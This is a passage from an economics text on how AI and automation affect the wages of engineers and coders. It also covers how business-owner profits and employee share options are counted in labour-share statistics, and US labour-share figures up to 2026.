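$$\frac{w_C}{w_S} = \left(\frac{A\Phi}{\mu}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a price 20 per cent above cost lowers the ratio by 31 per cent. The monopolist makes less AI to keep the price high, so it hires fewer engineers and its AI displaces fewer coders. Coders earn more than they would under competition, engineers earn less and the economy produces less. The transition starts at the same level of productivity but takes longer to finish.

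Jackson and Kanik prove that the markup grows more slowly than AI's productivity, so engineers still pull further ahead as AI improves. But some of the income from AI now goes to the company's owners as profit.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The engineers' advantage depends on AI being unable to replace them. Jackson and Kanik allow AI to help make AI, but only by replacing the coders in that sector. This doesn't affect wages during the original transition, but afterwards the wage gap widens without limit. If one unit of AI could also do the work of one engineer, no firm would pay an engineer more than the price of that unit, and the engineers' advantage would disappear. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI company Anthropic has made AI that improves AI the core of its business plan. Anthropic is therefore trying to build AI that can replace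 the kind of engineers it employs.

The model also fixes the number of workers of each kind, although a large wage gap should encourage coders to retrain. Retraining doesn't change the wage ratio during the transition. If a quarter of the coders in the example became engineers when $A$ was 2.5, the ratio would stay at about 1.56. But the transition would end sooner, when $A$ is about 2.68 instead of 3.46. If the same number retrained when $A$ was 3.46, the transition would already be over and the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.8. Retraining can therefore narrow the gap only if AI is productive enough or enough people retrain.

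The most unrealistic assumption is that people make AI without computers. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compares spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, Minimax and Z.ai. At all three, computing cost more than salaries and everything else combined. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, of which Epoch AI attributes $6.8 billion to computing and at most $2.9 billion to staff.

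Jackson and Kanik acknowledge that owners of scarce computing capacity would receive part of the gain from AI. We can see how much this matters by adding computing to the production function for AI. If computing has a share $\kappa$ in AI production and its rental price is $R$, the wage result becomes

$$\left(\frac{w_C}{w_S}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{R}{w_S}\right)^{\kappa} = A\Phi',$$

where $\Phi'$ is a new constant. Engineers and owners of computers now compete for the same gain. Suppose computing has a share of one half and AI becomes twice as productive. If chips are so scarce that their rental price quadruples relative to the coder's wage, the engineers' relative wage doesn't rise at all. If chips are easy to produce, more of the gain goes to the engineers. Their wages therefore depend on the supply of chips as well as on AI's productivity.

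Romer's argument suggests a further problem with Jackson and Kanik's equations, in which making twice as much AI requires twice as many builders. But a company trains a model once and can then serve many customers with it. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion, and it spent $2.7 billion on the computing that served its customers. The other $1.8 billion was income above the cost of production, which Romer's argument requires. This covered less than half of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on computing for research and development, which excludes researchers' salaries. Investors had to fund the rest, presumably because they expected larger profits later.

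When a company can reuse a model, what it will pay an engineer depends on how much profit her work can bring in before competitors catch up, the size of the market, and how many other engineers could do the same work. The prediction that coders' wages fall is fairly robust, since it requires only a cheap substitute for them. The formula for the engineers' wages is much less reliable, because even the monopoly version, which allows a price above cost, assumes that each extra unit of AI needs more of the engineers' time.

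### When wages drive invention

The builders in Jackson and Kanik's model produce AI but don't make it more productive, because $A$ rises for reasons outside the model. Hémous and Olsen (2022), in *The Rise of the Machines*, instead let the economy determine what people invent. Inventions either automate work, replacing low-skill workers with machines, or introduce new products, which create demand for both low-skill and high-skill workers.

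The incentive to automate rises with wages. Suppose a robot costs $18 an hour to run and a picker earns $20. Replacing her saves $2 an hour. If her wage rises by 20 per cent to $24, the saving triples to $6, and designing such robots becomes much more profitable. In the working-paper version, Hémous and Olsen describe an early phase in which low-skill wages are too low to encourage much automation, so inequality and the labour share stay constant. As those wages grow, a larger share of inventions automate work. The skill premium then rises and the labour share falls, without any outside change in technology.

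Hémous and Olsen calibrated the model to the United States, and it reproduced the paths of the skill premium, the labour share and labour productivity. This is a stronger result than fitting the premium alone, since the capital–skill model of Krusell and colleagues, with its original elasticities, predicted a rising labour share. But a calibrated model can match past data for the wrong reasons, so the match does not prove that higher wages caused the automation.

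Forecasts depend on whether wages affect invention. In Jackson and Kanik's model, better AI lowers coders' wages, but the lower wages do not affect how fast AI improves. If wages do drive invention, a fall in low-skill pay should slow automation by making the next automating invention less profitable. A rise in pay would encourage automation. Higher wages for pickers could make picking robots worth designing, and the pickers could then lose part of what they had gained.

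So the number of engineers is not enough to predict what happens to pickers. An engineer increases demand for pickers when she designs a new product for them to pack, and reduces it when she designs a robot to do the packing. An economist who puts engineers in their own category still needs to know which of these two kinds of work pays them more.

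## Whether business owners' profits are pay for skill

Founders and other owner-managers take much of their income as profit. Models with a scarce third factor can explain the fall in the measured labour share only if some of this profit is pay for skill. Neither a firm's accounts nor its owner's tax return shows how much of the profit is pay for skill.

### Wage, return and rent in one figure

Suppose an engineer owns a firm that installs warehouse robots. She takes no salary, and the firm makes a profit of $500,000 a year. Another company would pay her $200,000 for similar work, and the $1 million she has invested in equipment would earn $70,000 elsewhere at 7 per cent. The remaining $230,000 is economic rent, because she would stay in the business without it. It might come from exceptional skill, from an old friendship with the head of a warehouse chain, or from an exclusive licence to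 sell a popular robot. Someone who bought the firm could take over the licence, but not her skill or her friendship.

In *Getting Income Shares Right* (2002), the economist Douglas Gollin compared three rules for dividing the income of the self-employed between labour and capital. Under these rules, statisticians count all of it as labour income, divide it in the same proportions as income in the rest of the economy, or credit each self-employed person with an average employee's pay. They can also estimate what the owner would earn as an employee and count the rest as capital income, or estimate a normal return on her equipment and count the rest as labour income. The table applies all five rules to the engineer, assuming that labour receives 70 per cent of other income and that an average employee earns $80,000.

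| Rule | Labour income | Capital income |
|---|---|---|
| All labour | $500,000 | $0 |
| Same proportions as the rest of the economy | $350,000 | $150,000 |
| Average employee's pay | $80,000 | $420,000 |
| Her own likely salary, rest to capital | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Normal return on equipment, rest to labour | $430,000 | $70,000 |

The last two rules use accurate figures for her salary and her equipment, but their results differ by $230,000 because each assigns the whole rent to the side it calculates as a remainder.

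Gollin compared countries, some with very large numbers of self-employed farmers and traders. When he counted only employees' pay as labour income, labour shares ranged from about 5 to 80 per cent. With his adjustments, most countries fell between 65 and 80 per cent. The choice of rule matters less for a street trader, who has little equipment or rent, than for a rich business owner.

American national accountants treat all the profit of S-corporations as capital income. In a 2018 study of US inequality, Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman did the same but counted 70 per cent of partnership profit as labour income. Profits from two identical dental practices could therefore be classified differently if one was an S-corporation and the other a partnership.

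### When the owner dies or retires

Smith, Yagan and colleagues tried to measure the division directly in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019). They used anonymised US tax records from 2001 to 2014 to link 11 million S-corporations and partnerships to their owners and workers. In 2014, 84 per cent of the highest-earning 0.1 per cent of taxpayers had some income from such pass-through businesses. That income totalled $264 billion, compared with $33 billion in pay for the top executives of 1,500 large listed companies.

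For owners in the top 1 per cent but below the top 0.1 per cent, the typical firm is a single office of consultants, lawyers, doctors or dentists. In the top 0.1 per cent, it is a regional business with about 100 employees and $20 million in sales, such as a car dealer, a drinks distributor or a large law firm. Most owners have only one firm, and they are about as old as people with high salaries. This suggests that they work in their businesses, but it does not show how much of the profit comes from their work.

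Smith and colleagues estimated that by studying what happened to firms after an owner died. They identified 765 firms where the owner who died was under 65, had an income above $1 million and held at least a fifth of the firm. They compared these with firms of the same legal form and similar size in the same industry, whose surviving owners were similar in age and income.

Profits in the two groups had followed the same trend before the death. Four years after it, annual profit per worker, based on the number of workers employed before the death, had fallen by $20,591 relative to the comparison firms. This was 54 per cent of the comparison firms' average of $38,401 per worker. The owners who died had held 65.7 per cent of their firms on average, so Smith and colleagues divided 54 by 0.657 and concluded that losing all the owners would cut profit by 82 per cent.

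That division assumes that each owner contributes in proportion to her shareholding. When Smith and colleagues apply it to retiring owners who held half of the firm or less, they get a fall of 140 per cent. That estimate is imprecise, but an owner's work cannot account for more than the whole profit. Some owners probably contribute more than their shareholdings suggest, and for them dividing by the shareholding exaggerates the effect.

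A sudden death might also damage a firm in ways that a planned departure would not, so Smith and colleagues studied retirements too. They found 5,312 firms that had paid wages to at least one owner for four years and then paid none to any owner for two, which they took as a sign of retirement. After the same adjustment, profit fell by 83 per cent. The death of an owner aged 75 or over, who was less likely to be running the firm, had no clear effect. Retirement is also an imperfect test, because owners choose when to leave, and someone who expects to lose her biggest customer may retire first.

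For the top 1 per cent, million-dollar earners and the top 0.1 per cent, the estimates from deaths and retirements range from 60 to 92 per cent and average 77 per cent. Smith and colleagues round this to three-quarters.

They also found signs that owners relabel pay as profit to get the S-corporation tax break, which is worth 3.8 percentage points. In the year a firm switched from a C-corporation to an S-corporation, its wage bill fell by 2.3 per cent of sales and its profit rose by 1.7 per cent of sales. This relabelling lowers the measured labour share.

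If three-quarters of pass-through profit is labour income, 67 per cent of Americans with incomes above $1 million received most of their income from labour, compared with 35 per cent if only wages are counted. These figures include estimates of income that doesn't appear on personal tax returns, such as profits that companies retain. Labour income made up only 47 per cent of the group's total income, because its richest members own the most capital. For the top 1 per cent, the share was 52 per cent.

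### Dependence on the owner and productive skill

Smith and colleagues use "human capital" to mean "all inalienable factors embodied in business owners", which includes an owner's contacts, reputation and ability to extract rents as well as her knowledge and skill.

If the rent came from the licence, the robot engineer's death would reduce profit from $500,000 to $300,000, or by 40 per cent, because her heirs would have to hire a manager for $200,000. If the rent came from her skill or her friendship, the heirs would lose it too, and profit would fall to $70,000, or by 86 per cent. A large fall is therefore evidence that the rent did not come from the licence, but it does not show whether the source was skill or friendship. Smith and colleagues accept this, and stress that owners' returns may include rewards for unproductive behaviour or elite connections.

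The broad definition suits a study of inheritance better than a model of wages. Another engineer with the same skill could install more robots, while someone else who is friends with the head of the warehouse chain would mostly compete for the same contract.

The test can also miss productive skill. If the engineer wrote control software that her firm still uses after her death, Smith and colleagues' method counts the continuing income from it as a return on nonhuman capital. The method measures the income lost when an owner leaves, which can be more or less than what her skill produced.

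A fall of three-quarters in profits also does not mean that owners are hard to replace. In the example, $200,000 of the fall is just the cost of a competent manager. Earlier studies of firms that replaced one chief executive with another found effects of 10 to 25 per cent on operating profitability. Smith and colleagues point out that such studies measure only the difference between two managers, often at larger firms. That difference is closer to the relevant number for a model with a scarce third factor, because scarcity depends on how well someone else could do the job.

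### The dispute over capital's part

Saez and Zucman (2020), in *Trends in US Income and Wealth Inequality*, accept that some S-corporation profit is pay, but think about half of the profit, rather than a quarter, is a return on capital. S-corporations made $354 billion in profit in 2014, and the Federal Reserve valued their equity at $2,988 billion. If only a quarter of the profit belongs to capital, the return on that equity was 3.0 per cent. Listed companies earned 6.5 per cent, or about 5.5 per cent without the very largest. Giving capital half of the profit raises the S-corporation return to 5.9 per cent.

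The Federal Reserve values S-corporations by applying the ratio of market value to book value at listed firms in the same industry, then subtracting 25 per cent because private firms are harder to sell. This overstates S-corporations' value if listed firms own more valuable brands or patents. Saez and Zucman also compare returns on assets within industries, which avoids having to value equity. In durable-goods wholesaling, 70 per cent of S-corporation profit would have to go to capital for it to earn the same return as at listed firms. But listed firms' returns may include rents from their market position, in which case the comparison assumes that a small wholesaler's capital earns similar rents.

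Saez and Zucman also object to how Smith and colleagues used the deaths. The main estimates give every firm equal weight, although S-corporations with more than $50 million in assets made 21 per cent of all S-corporation profit in 2014. Some firms also closed after the owner's death, and Smith and colleagues recorded their profit as zero unless most of the staff moved together to another employer. When a medical practice closes, its X-ray machine can keep earning money at a hospital, so not all of the practice's profit was pay for the doctor's work.

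Saez and Zucman calculate that correcting for large firms adds 17 percentage points to capital's share of profits and correcting for closed firms adds 8, which raises it from 25 to 50 per cent. Large firms earn 21 per cent of profits, and the 17 points are 80 per cent of that. This is too high, because capital's original share already included a quarter of those firms' profits. Raising capital's share at these firms from 25 to 80 per cent adds only about 12 points, for a total of about 45 per cent.

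Smith and colleagues had considered large firms in their original article. When they weighted firms by profit, an owner's death cut profit by 87 per cent at firms with annual profits below $50 million. These firms earned 72 per cent of the pass-through profit that went to the top 1 per cent, so about 62 per cent of that profit would be a return to human capital even if larger firms did not depend on their owners at all. But Saez and Zucman's threshold is $50 million in *assets*, which many firms with much lower profits exceed. They estimate that the samples contain no more than a few dozen firms above that threshold, so the result for those firms is uncertain.

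Both sides agree that size matters. In a later argument about how to value private firms, Smith, Zidar and Zwick defended treating businesses above $50 million differently because their data showed different patterns by firm size (*Report on "Top Wealth in America"*, 2022). Saez and Zucman now count as capital income 25 per cent of roughly the first $4 million of a taxpayer's S-corporation profit and 75 per cent of the rest. *Income Inequality in the United States* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman, 2026) still uses a series that includes these revisions.

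The dispute has only a modest effect on estimates for the top 1 per cent as a whole. Smith and colleagues estimate capital's share of the group's 2014 income at 48 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in Saez and Zucman's revised series. The evidence is good enough to reject the national accountants' treatment of S-corporation profit as entirely capital income, but not to count the same fraction of profit as labour income for a dentist and the owner of a retail chain.

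### Unpaid work that becomes an asset

An owner can also turn her work into something she can sell. Suppose the engineer spends her first two years finding customers and writing software, and pays herself $50,000 a year when she could have earned $200,000 elsewhere. She has invested $300,000 of unpaid work in the firm. If she later sells the firm, including its customer list and software, she is paid for that work through a capital gain.

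Anmol Bhandari and Ellen McGrattan call the value that owners build in this way *sweat equity*. In *Sweat Equity in U.S. Private Business* (2021), they estimated that it was worth 1.2 times US GDP, about as much as the fixed assets that private businesses use. A typical owner could sell or bequeath only 26 per cent of hers. The other 74 per cent resembles human capital, because it loses its value when she leaves. The similarity to Smith and colleagues' three-quarters may be a coincidence, because they divided annual profit rather than the value of an asset.

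Sweat equity also explains a disagreement about the very rich. Smith and colleagues mention Bill Gates as a founder who received sweat equity, and so a larger share of his company's profit than investors who had put in the same amount of money. Saez and Zucman count all of his present income as capital income, because he could stop working without losing it. Both descriptions can be true, because his past work helps explain how he acquired the shares, but a forecast of his income next year doesn't need to include any work.

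### How far the results apply to technology founders

The firms in these studies are mostly unlike technology start-ups. An S-corporation cannot have more than 100 owners or more than one class of shares, which rules out companies financed by venture capital. Such companies are usually C-corporations, and US tax data do not systematically link C-corporations to their owners. In 2014, software publishers organised as C-corporations made $15.0 billion in profit, while pass-through software publishers made less than $0.5 billion for owners with incomes above $1 million. Pass-through law firms made $28.6 billion for owners in the same income group.

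The results should apply best to an engineer with a small consulting firm. Her income, like a dentist's, is limited by her own time, and her clients may leave when she does. The results apply less well even to car dealers, whose profit may depend partly on a manufacturer's franchise that a new owner could take over. Income from software depends much less on its author's time or presence.

A technology company also depends less on its founder as it grows. At the start, it may have little to sell without her. Later, it owns code, patents and a customer base, and other people can run it. Saez and Zucman point out that the financial data company Bloomberg showed no sign of becoming less profitable while its founder, Michael Bloomberg, was mayor of New York from 2002 to 2013. Other people may also come to own most of a company as it grows. Jeff Bezos held 48 per cent of Amazon before it listed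 on the stock market in 1997, but by 2018 the vast majority of its profit belonged to other shareholders.

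## Employees paid in shares and the measured labour share

A salaried engineer can't choose to take her pay as profit, as an owner-manager can, but if her employer pays her partly in shares or share options (*equity pay*), some of her pay can still be counted as capital income in the national accounts. Part of the fall in labour's measured share may therefore come from a change in how firms pay skilled people.

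### One engineer's share options

Suppose that in 2019 a robotics company gives an engineer an option to buy 1,000 of its shares at $100 each, the price that day, starting in 2024. The option is worth about $40,000 in 2019, because the shares may rise and she need not buy them if they fall. In 2024 the price is $180, so she *exercises* the option and pays $100,000 for shares worth $180,000. She sells them in 2026 at $210 each. The company could instead have given her 400 restricted shares, also worth $40,000 in 2019, which would have become fully hers (*vested*) in 2024. The table shows what would appear in tax records in each case.

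| | Non-qualified option | Incentive option | Restricted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, grant | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2024, exercise or vesting | $80,000 in wages | Nothing | $72,000 in wages |
| 2024–2026, dividends | Capital income | Capital income | Capital income |
| 2026, sale | $30,000 capital gain | $110,000 capital gain | $12,000 capital gain |

Incentive and non-qualified options differ only in tax law, which lets employees treat the whole profit on incentive options as a long-term capital gain, up to a limit on the options' value. Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan (2021) explain in *Human Capitalists* that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, counts the gain on a non-qualified option as wages in the year of exercise. It never counts incentive options as wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) takes most of its compensation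 figures from the same accounts.

National accountants measure income from current production, so they also leave out capital gains, including the $110,000 from the incentive option. But the engineer's work still added to the company's output, and she presumably accepted a lower salary because of the option. The company's recorded profit is therefore higher, because there is less recorded pay to subtract from that output.

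International guidelines recommend counting an option as pay when the company grants it, but the BEA lacks the data to do so. The guidelines' approach is more defensible because the $40,000 is what the company gave up for her work, while the rest of her gain depends on the share price, like any other investor's. If the price had fallen to $90, she would have let the option lapse, and statisticians would have recorded no equity pay for the five years she spent earning it.

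The delay between grant and exercise matters most when equity pay is growing. Eisfeldt and colleagues give an example in which grants grow by 12 per cent a year, two-thirds are non-qualified, and employees exercise all the non-qualified grants after five years. The equity pay recorded in any year is then only 37 per cent of that year's grants. This figure uses the value of the exercised grants when the company made them. If they had doubled in value by exercise, as the engineer's option did, the figure would be 73 per cent.

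Eisfeldt and colleagues estimate that between a third and a half of equity pay comes as incentive options and so never counts as wages. The upper figure is from a 1999 survey of how many plans offered these options, which is a poor guide to how much equity pay they made up. Restricted shares, which do count as wages when they vest, had grown to about half of equity pay by 2014, so the part that never counts as wages has probably shrunk.

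### Equity pay in American manufacturing

Eisfeldt and colleagues measured equity pay when companies grant it, using the number of shares that listed companies must report having set aside for employees. Data for 1996 to 2005 suggested that a share stays in this reserve for 5.7 years on average before the company grants it, so they divided the value of each company's reserve by six to estimate its annual grants. A company with $600 million of reserved shares would count as granting $100 million a year. They did this for 5,271 companies between 1960 and 2019, scaled the results to match data on manufacturing industries, and added them to the wages of non-production workers, whom they defined as high-skilled labour.

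In the published version of their paper, Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan (2022) report that equity made up 36 per cent of high-skilled workers' pay in US manufacturing from 2010 to 2019. High-skilled workers' wages fell from 17 per cent of the sector's value added in the 1980s to 11 per cent in the 2010s. Counting equity pay almost eliminates this fall, and makes the decline in the share of value added going to all manufacturing workers about a third smaller.

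People below the top level of management received 78 per cent of equity pay. But company filings do not identify the recipients, so Eisfeldt and colleagues assume that all equity pay went to non-production workers, a category that includes office clerks as well as engineers. The shares that companies reserve for employees also include some that they may never grant. Valuing new options with a standard pricing formula gives somewhat lower figures, which Eisfeldt and colleagues attribute mainly to companies understating the value of their options.

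The reduction of a third comes from a wage-only series, which excludes benefits and exercised options. When Eisfeldt and colleagues adjusted the BEA's figures for manufacturing, which include both, adding equity pay reduced the decline by 20 per cent. Even that may be too high, because some option income may still be counted twice. To avoid this, they subtracted two-thirds of the grants made five years earlier, at their original value. If share prices had risen since, the BEA would have recorded a larger amount than they removed.

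Equity pay alone also gives limited support to the models with a scarce third factor. In the economy of 100, automation lowered the measured labour share only if less than two-thirds of the scarce factor's income was recorded as wages. In manufacturing, wages were 64 per cent of high-skilled pay, and statisticians also record some of the other 36 per cent as wages, so the total recorded as wages is probably above two-thirds.

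### Whether equipment complements skilled workers

Leaving out equity pay can also bias estimates of how easily equipment replaces skilled workers. If the two are complements, cheaper equipment should raise skilled workers' income relative to that of equipment's owners. But skilled wages fell as a share of manufacturing value added, while physical capital's share stayed roughly flat. Eisfeldt and colleagues estimated a model similar to that of Krusell and colleagues. When they counted only wages as skilled workers' income, skilled workers and equipment appeared to be substitutes, but including even a small part of equity pay made them appear to be complements.

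They put the elasticity of substitution between physical capital and skilled workers at 0.66, based on a comparison of industries, and the elasticity between capital and unskilled labour at 1.21. For the model to fit the sector's history with the same 0.66 elasticity, 91 per cent of equity pay had to count as a reward for skilled workers' marginal product. They concluded that companies had mostly used shares to replace wages and had not raised total pay much. This conclusion assumes that one elasticity describes both the differences between industries and sixty years of change within the sector.

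Skilled workers' income rose more in industries where equipment became cheaper, but the relationship is weak. When equipment prices fell by one standard deviation, skilled workers' share of income rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation. High-technology industries could also have adopted equity pay for other reasons, such as a shortage of cash in young companies. But the pattern also appears within individual companies over time, and in the fraction of a company's shares reserved for employees, which a rising share price does not directly inflate.

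Ohanian and colleagues found weaker complementarity in data up to 2019. Unrecorded equity pay, rather than AI, might also explain this, because omitting it would make skilled workers seem to gain less from cheaper equipment than they did.

### Owners' pay recorded as profit

Suppose the corporate sector consists of a robot maker, which pays its employees 50 out of an income of 100, and a law firm, which pays its employees 16 out of an income of 20. The sector's labour share is 66 out of 120, or 55 per cent. If the law firm becomes a partnership, it leaves the corporate sector in the national accounts, and the sector's labour share falls to 50 per cent even though nobody's earnings have changed.

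Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, estimated how much firms' reorganisation as pass-through businesses has contributed to the decline in the labour share since a 1986 tax reform made that form more attractive. Among incorporated law firms, for example, ordinary C-corporations' share of receipts fell from 76 per cent in 1994 to 33 per cent in 2016.

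One correction covers S-corporations, which stay in the corporate sector. It repeats an earlier comparison of firms before and after a switch from C-corporation to S-corporation, this time with 183,000 firms and separate estimates by size. After the switch, the wage bill fell by about 3.3 per cent of sales at the smallest firms and 1.1 per cent at firms with sales of $10 million to $100 million. The largest firms showed no clear effect. These estimates imply that S-corporations relabelled $99 billion of pay as profit in 2017. Counting that sum as labour income raises the corporate labour share by 0.89 percentage points.

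Smith and colleagues also moved partnership income back into the corporate sector, but only the amount above its 1986 share of GDP. This adjustment moved $1.07 trillion of income in 2017, of which they classified 67 per cent as pay, and raised the labour share by 0.79 points.

The official corporate labour share fell from 62.9 per cent in 1978 to 57.9 per cent in 2017. With both corrections it falls only to 59.5 per cent, so reorganisation accounts for about a third of the decline. Other assumptions put reorganisation's contribution between a quarter and 40 per cent. The estimate would be too high if many law and consulting firms would have grown as partnerships regardless of the tax rules. It would be too low if new S-corporations, whose returns tax inspectors can compare with earlier ones, relabel less pay as profit than firms that have always been S-corporations.

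Smith and colleagues counted about 42 per cent of partnership owners' 2014 income as pay. Their earlier study of owner deaths suggested a much higher share, three-quarters, for pass-through profit. The partnership figure is lower because they were estimating only what a C-corporation would have reported as wages, which excludes much of what owners earn from their skill and contacts.

### Research recorded as investment

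Eisfeldt and colleagues also discuss an accounting change that Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng analysed in 2020. The BEA used to treat research as a running cost in the national accounts, but now treats it as investment.

Suppose a company makes robots and earns 100 from them after paying for materials. It pays production workers 50 and researchers 20, and keeps 30 as profit. If research is counted as a running cost, the labour share is 70 per cent. If research is counted as an investment, the company has also produced designs worth 20, so its income is 120. The BEA assigns the additional 20 to capital, so pay is still 70 and the labour share is 58 per cent. If the company spent only 5 on research and kept 45 as profit, the two methods would give 55 and 52 per cent, so the gap between them widens as research spending grows.

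The change makes sense because a design, like a robot, can earn income for years. But designs also become obsolete. If each year's research only replaces old designs, subtracting this depreciation returns the company's income to 100 and the labour share to 70 per cent. Labour shares calculated before depreciation are therefore particularly sensitive to the change.

Eisfeldt and colleagues object that much of the spending on such assets is pay, including equity pay. Researchers' salaries already count as labour income, so this objection is strongest for researchers who accepted options in place of salary. They helped finance the designs, and part of the return belongs to them.

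### Combining the corrections

Equity pay and pass-through businesses each account for about a third of a decline in labour's measured share, but the two figures cannot be added together because Eisfeldt and colleagues study the decline in manufacturing, while Smith and colleagues study the decline across all corporations. Manufacturing produces about a tenth of US output, so equity pay worth 7 per cent of its value added is about 0.7 per cent of the whole economy's. Software companies outside manufacturing also pay in shares, so the total for the economy is higher. We cannot estimate that total by applying the 7 per cent rate to every industry, because some, such as restaurants, rarely pay in shares.

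An economist who corrects the labour share for both equity pay and research can count the same income twice. Suppose the 20 that the company spent on research consisted of 15 in salaries and 5 in options. If the economist adds the options to labour income and then moves all 20 of the research investment from capital to labour, the 5 in options is counted twice.

Even the two corrections made by Smith and colleagues raise the labour share by 1.60 points together, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects (0.89 and 0.79 points). Including partnerships enlarges the corporate sector, so the $99 billion of relabelled S-corporation pay becomes a smaller fraction of it. To combine corrections, an economist has to express each one in dollars for the same sector and year, remove any overlap, and recalculate the labour share.

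### The labour share in 2026

The BLS's labour share for businesses outside farming fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (BLS, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). It peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and was still 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). The share fell again in the third quarter of 2026. Labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 per cent that quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026, citing the BLS release of 5 November).

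BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that corporate profits rose by another $206 billion. Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the US. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. According to Fortune (2026), the share was 58 per cent in 1980 and 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

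| Measure | What counts as pay | Divided by | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | Employees' pay, plus an estimate for owners' hours | Output of businesses outside farming | 63.9% (early 2000) | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Pay in gross domestic income | Employees' pay | All income, before depreciation and taxes | 58% (1980) | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| DiSalvo and York | Employees' pay | Income after depreciation and taxes on production and corporate profits | About 75% (1970s) | 68.3% (second quarter of 2026) |

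The second and third measures divide the same employee pay, about $16.2 trillion in the second quarter, by different measures of income. That pay was 50.4 per cent of the $32.2 trillion gross income, but DiSalvo and York divide it by the $23.7 trillion left after subtracting depreciation and the taxes they exclude. They point out that gross income includes tariff revenue, so higher tariffs lower the labour share even though the money goes to the government. Gross income also includes the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes. The think tank ITIF notes that rental income grew by 92 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, compared with 68 per cent for wages and salaries.

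The BLS figure excludes government, non-profit organisations and homeowners' imputed rent, but it values business owners' work at only the average employee's hourly pay. DiSalvo and York estimate that the share of proprietors' income counted as capital under this method has risen from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half, because owners' income per hour has grown faster than employees' pay.

The latest fall in the labour share provides little evidence about automation. As Bernstein explains, the labour share shrinks when productivity and prices together grow faster than hourly pay. In the business sector, hourly pay rose by 3.5 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, productivity by 2.1 per cent and the price of output by 4.7 per cent, according to BLS figures. The labour share therefore shrank by about 3.3 per cent, or a little under two percentage points. Productivity grew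 at about its long-run average rate, but prices rose unusually fast relative to labour costs. Productivity grew faster in the third quarter, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) finds that the labour share has fallen since the pandemic because it fell within industries, not because industries that need few workers grew. Relabelling could still have contributed, since a law firm that starts reporting its partners' pay as profit also lowers its industry's payroll share.

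### How much of the fall remains

Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, two of Smith's co-authors, argued again in 2026 that tax-driven reorganisation explains about a third of the decline. Bernstein accepts this but thinks the rest of the decline shows that workers have lost bargaining power, and he does not expect it to reverse soon. The economist Alex Tabarrok, writing on Marginal Revolution, also considers equity pay and concludes that capital gains can be labour income. That is true of the part that replaces salary, but Eisfeldt and colleagues' estimates cover new grants and exclude later gains on earlier grants, so they do not support counting the engineer's whole $110,000 as pay.

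DiSalvo and York go further and argue that the labour share is within its historical range. In their figures, shown in the first three rows of the table, employees' pay is almost the same share of net income as it was in the late 1940s. The 1970s column is approximate.

| Per 100 of net income | Late 1940s | 1970s | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | 69 | 75 | 68 |
| Proprietors' and partners' income | 18 | 10 | 9 |
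| Profits, interest and rent | 13 | 15 | 23 |
| Labour share if three-quarters of proprietors' income is pay | 83 | 83 | 75 |

This return to the level of the 1940s appears only if we leave out proprietors, many of whom were farmers at the time. As farming declined, many people went from self-employment to working for an employer, which raised employees' share of income without making labour as a whole better off. DiSalvo and York think that most proprietors' income is labour income. If we count three-quarters of it as pay, the labour share was about 83 per cent in both earlier periods and is about 75 per cent now.

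The tax adjustment also raises labour's measured share, because it subtracts corporate income tax from profits but not income tax from pay. Adding the corporate tax back would lower employees' current share from 68 to about 66 per cent, though it would also lower the earlier figures.

The labour share has therefore fallen substantially even after correcting for relabelled pay. In Smith and colleagues' corrected series, the corporate labour share fell by 3.4 points between 1978 and 2017, with all of the fall coming after the early 2000s. Their data end before the latest declines, so it is unknown how much of those declines is due to relabelling. As a share of net income, labour income has fallen by about seven or eight points since the 1970s. Correcting for relabelled S-corporation pay would reduce this fall only slightly, because the $99 billion involved was about half a per cent of GDP in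 2017.

The corrections also mostly add to the measured labour income of people who were already well paid, a point Bernstein makes about pass-through income. More than half of Smith and colleagues' adjustment comes from professional services, outpatient health care and finance.

Eisfeldt and colleagues' figures imply that manufacturing wages fell by about 16 percentage points as a share of value added after the 1980s, and that counting equity pay offsets about five of those points. High-skilled workers account for only about one of the remaining 11 points. Production workers, whose measured pay doesn't change when equity pay is counted, account for the other ten.

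## How inventors, managers and shareholders divide the gains from an invention

An engineer paid in shares gets part of the profit from her inventions, but how much depends on bargaining. When her skill and her employer's assets are worth more together than apart, a production function gives their combined output but does not determine how she and her employer divide it.

### One researcher and one company

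Suppose a researcher trains the AI that controls a company's warehouse robots. She and the company together earn $10 million a year after other costs. If she left, the company would earn $6 million with the best replacement it could find, after paying that person. Without the company's robots and computers, she would earn $1 million. The $6 million and $1 million are their *outside options*.

Her departure would cost the company $4 million, and without the company she would produce $9 million less. The two contributions add up to 13, but there is only 10 to divide, so both sides cannot receive everything they contribute. Any pay between $1 million and $4 million makes both better off than parting. If $V$ is the joint value, $o_W$ and $o_F$ are the outside options of the worker and the firm, and $b$ is the fraction of the surplus that she can bargain for, her pay is

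$$w = o_W + b\,(V - o_W - o_F).$$

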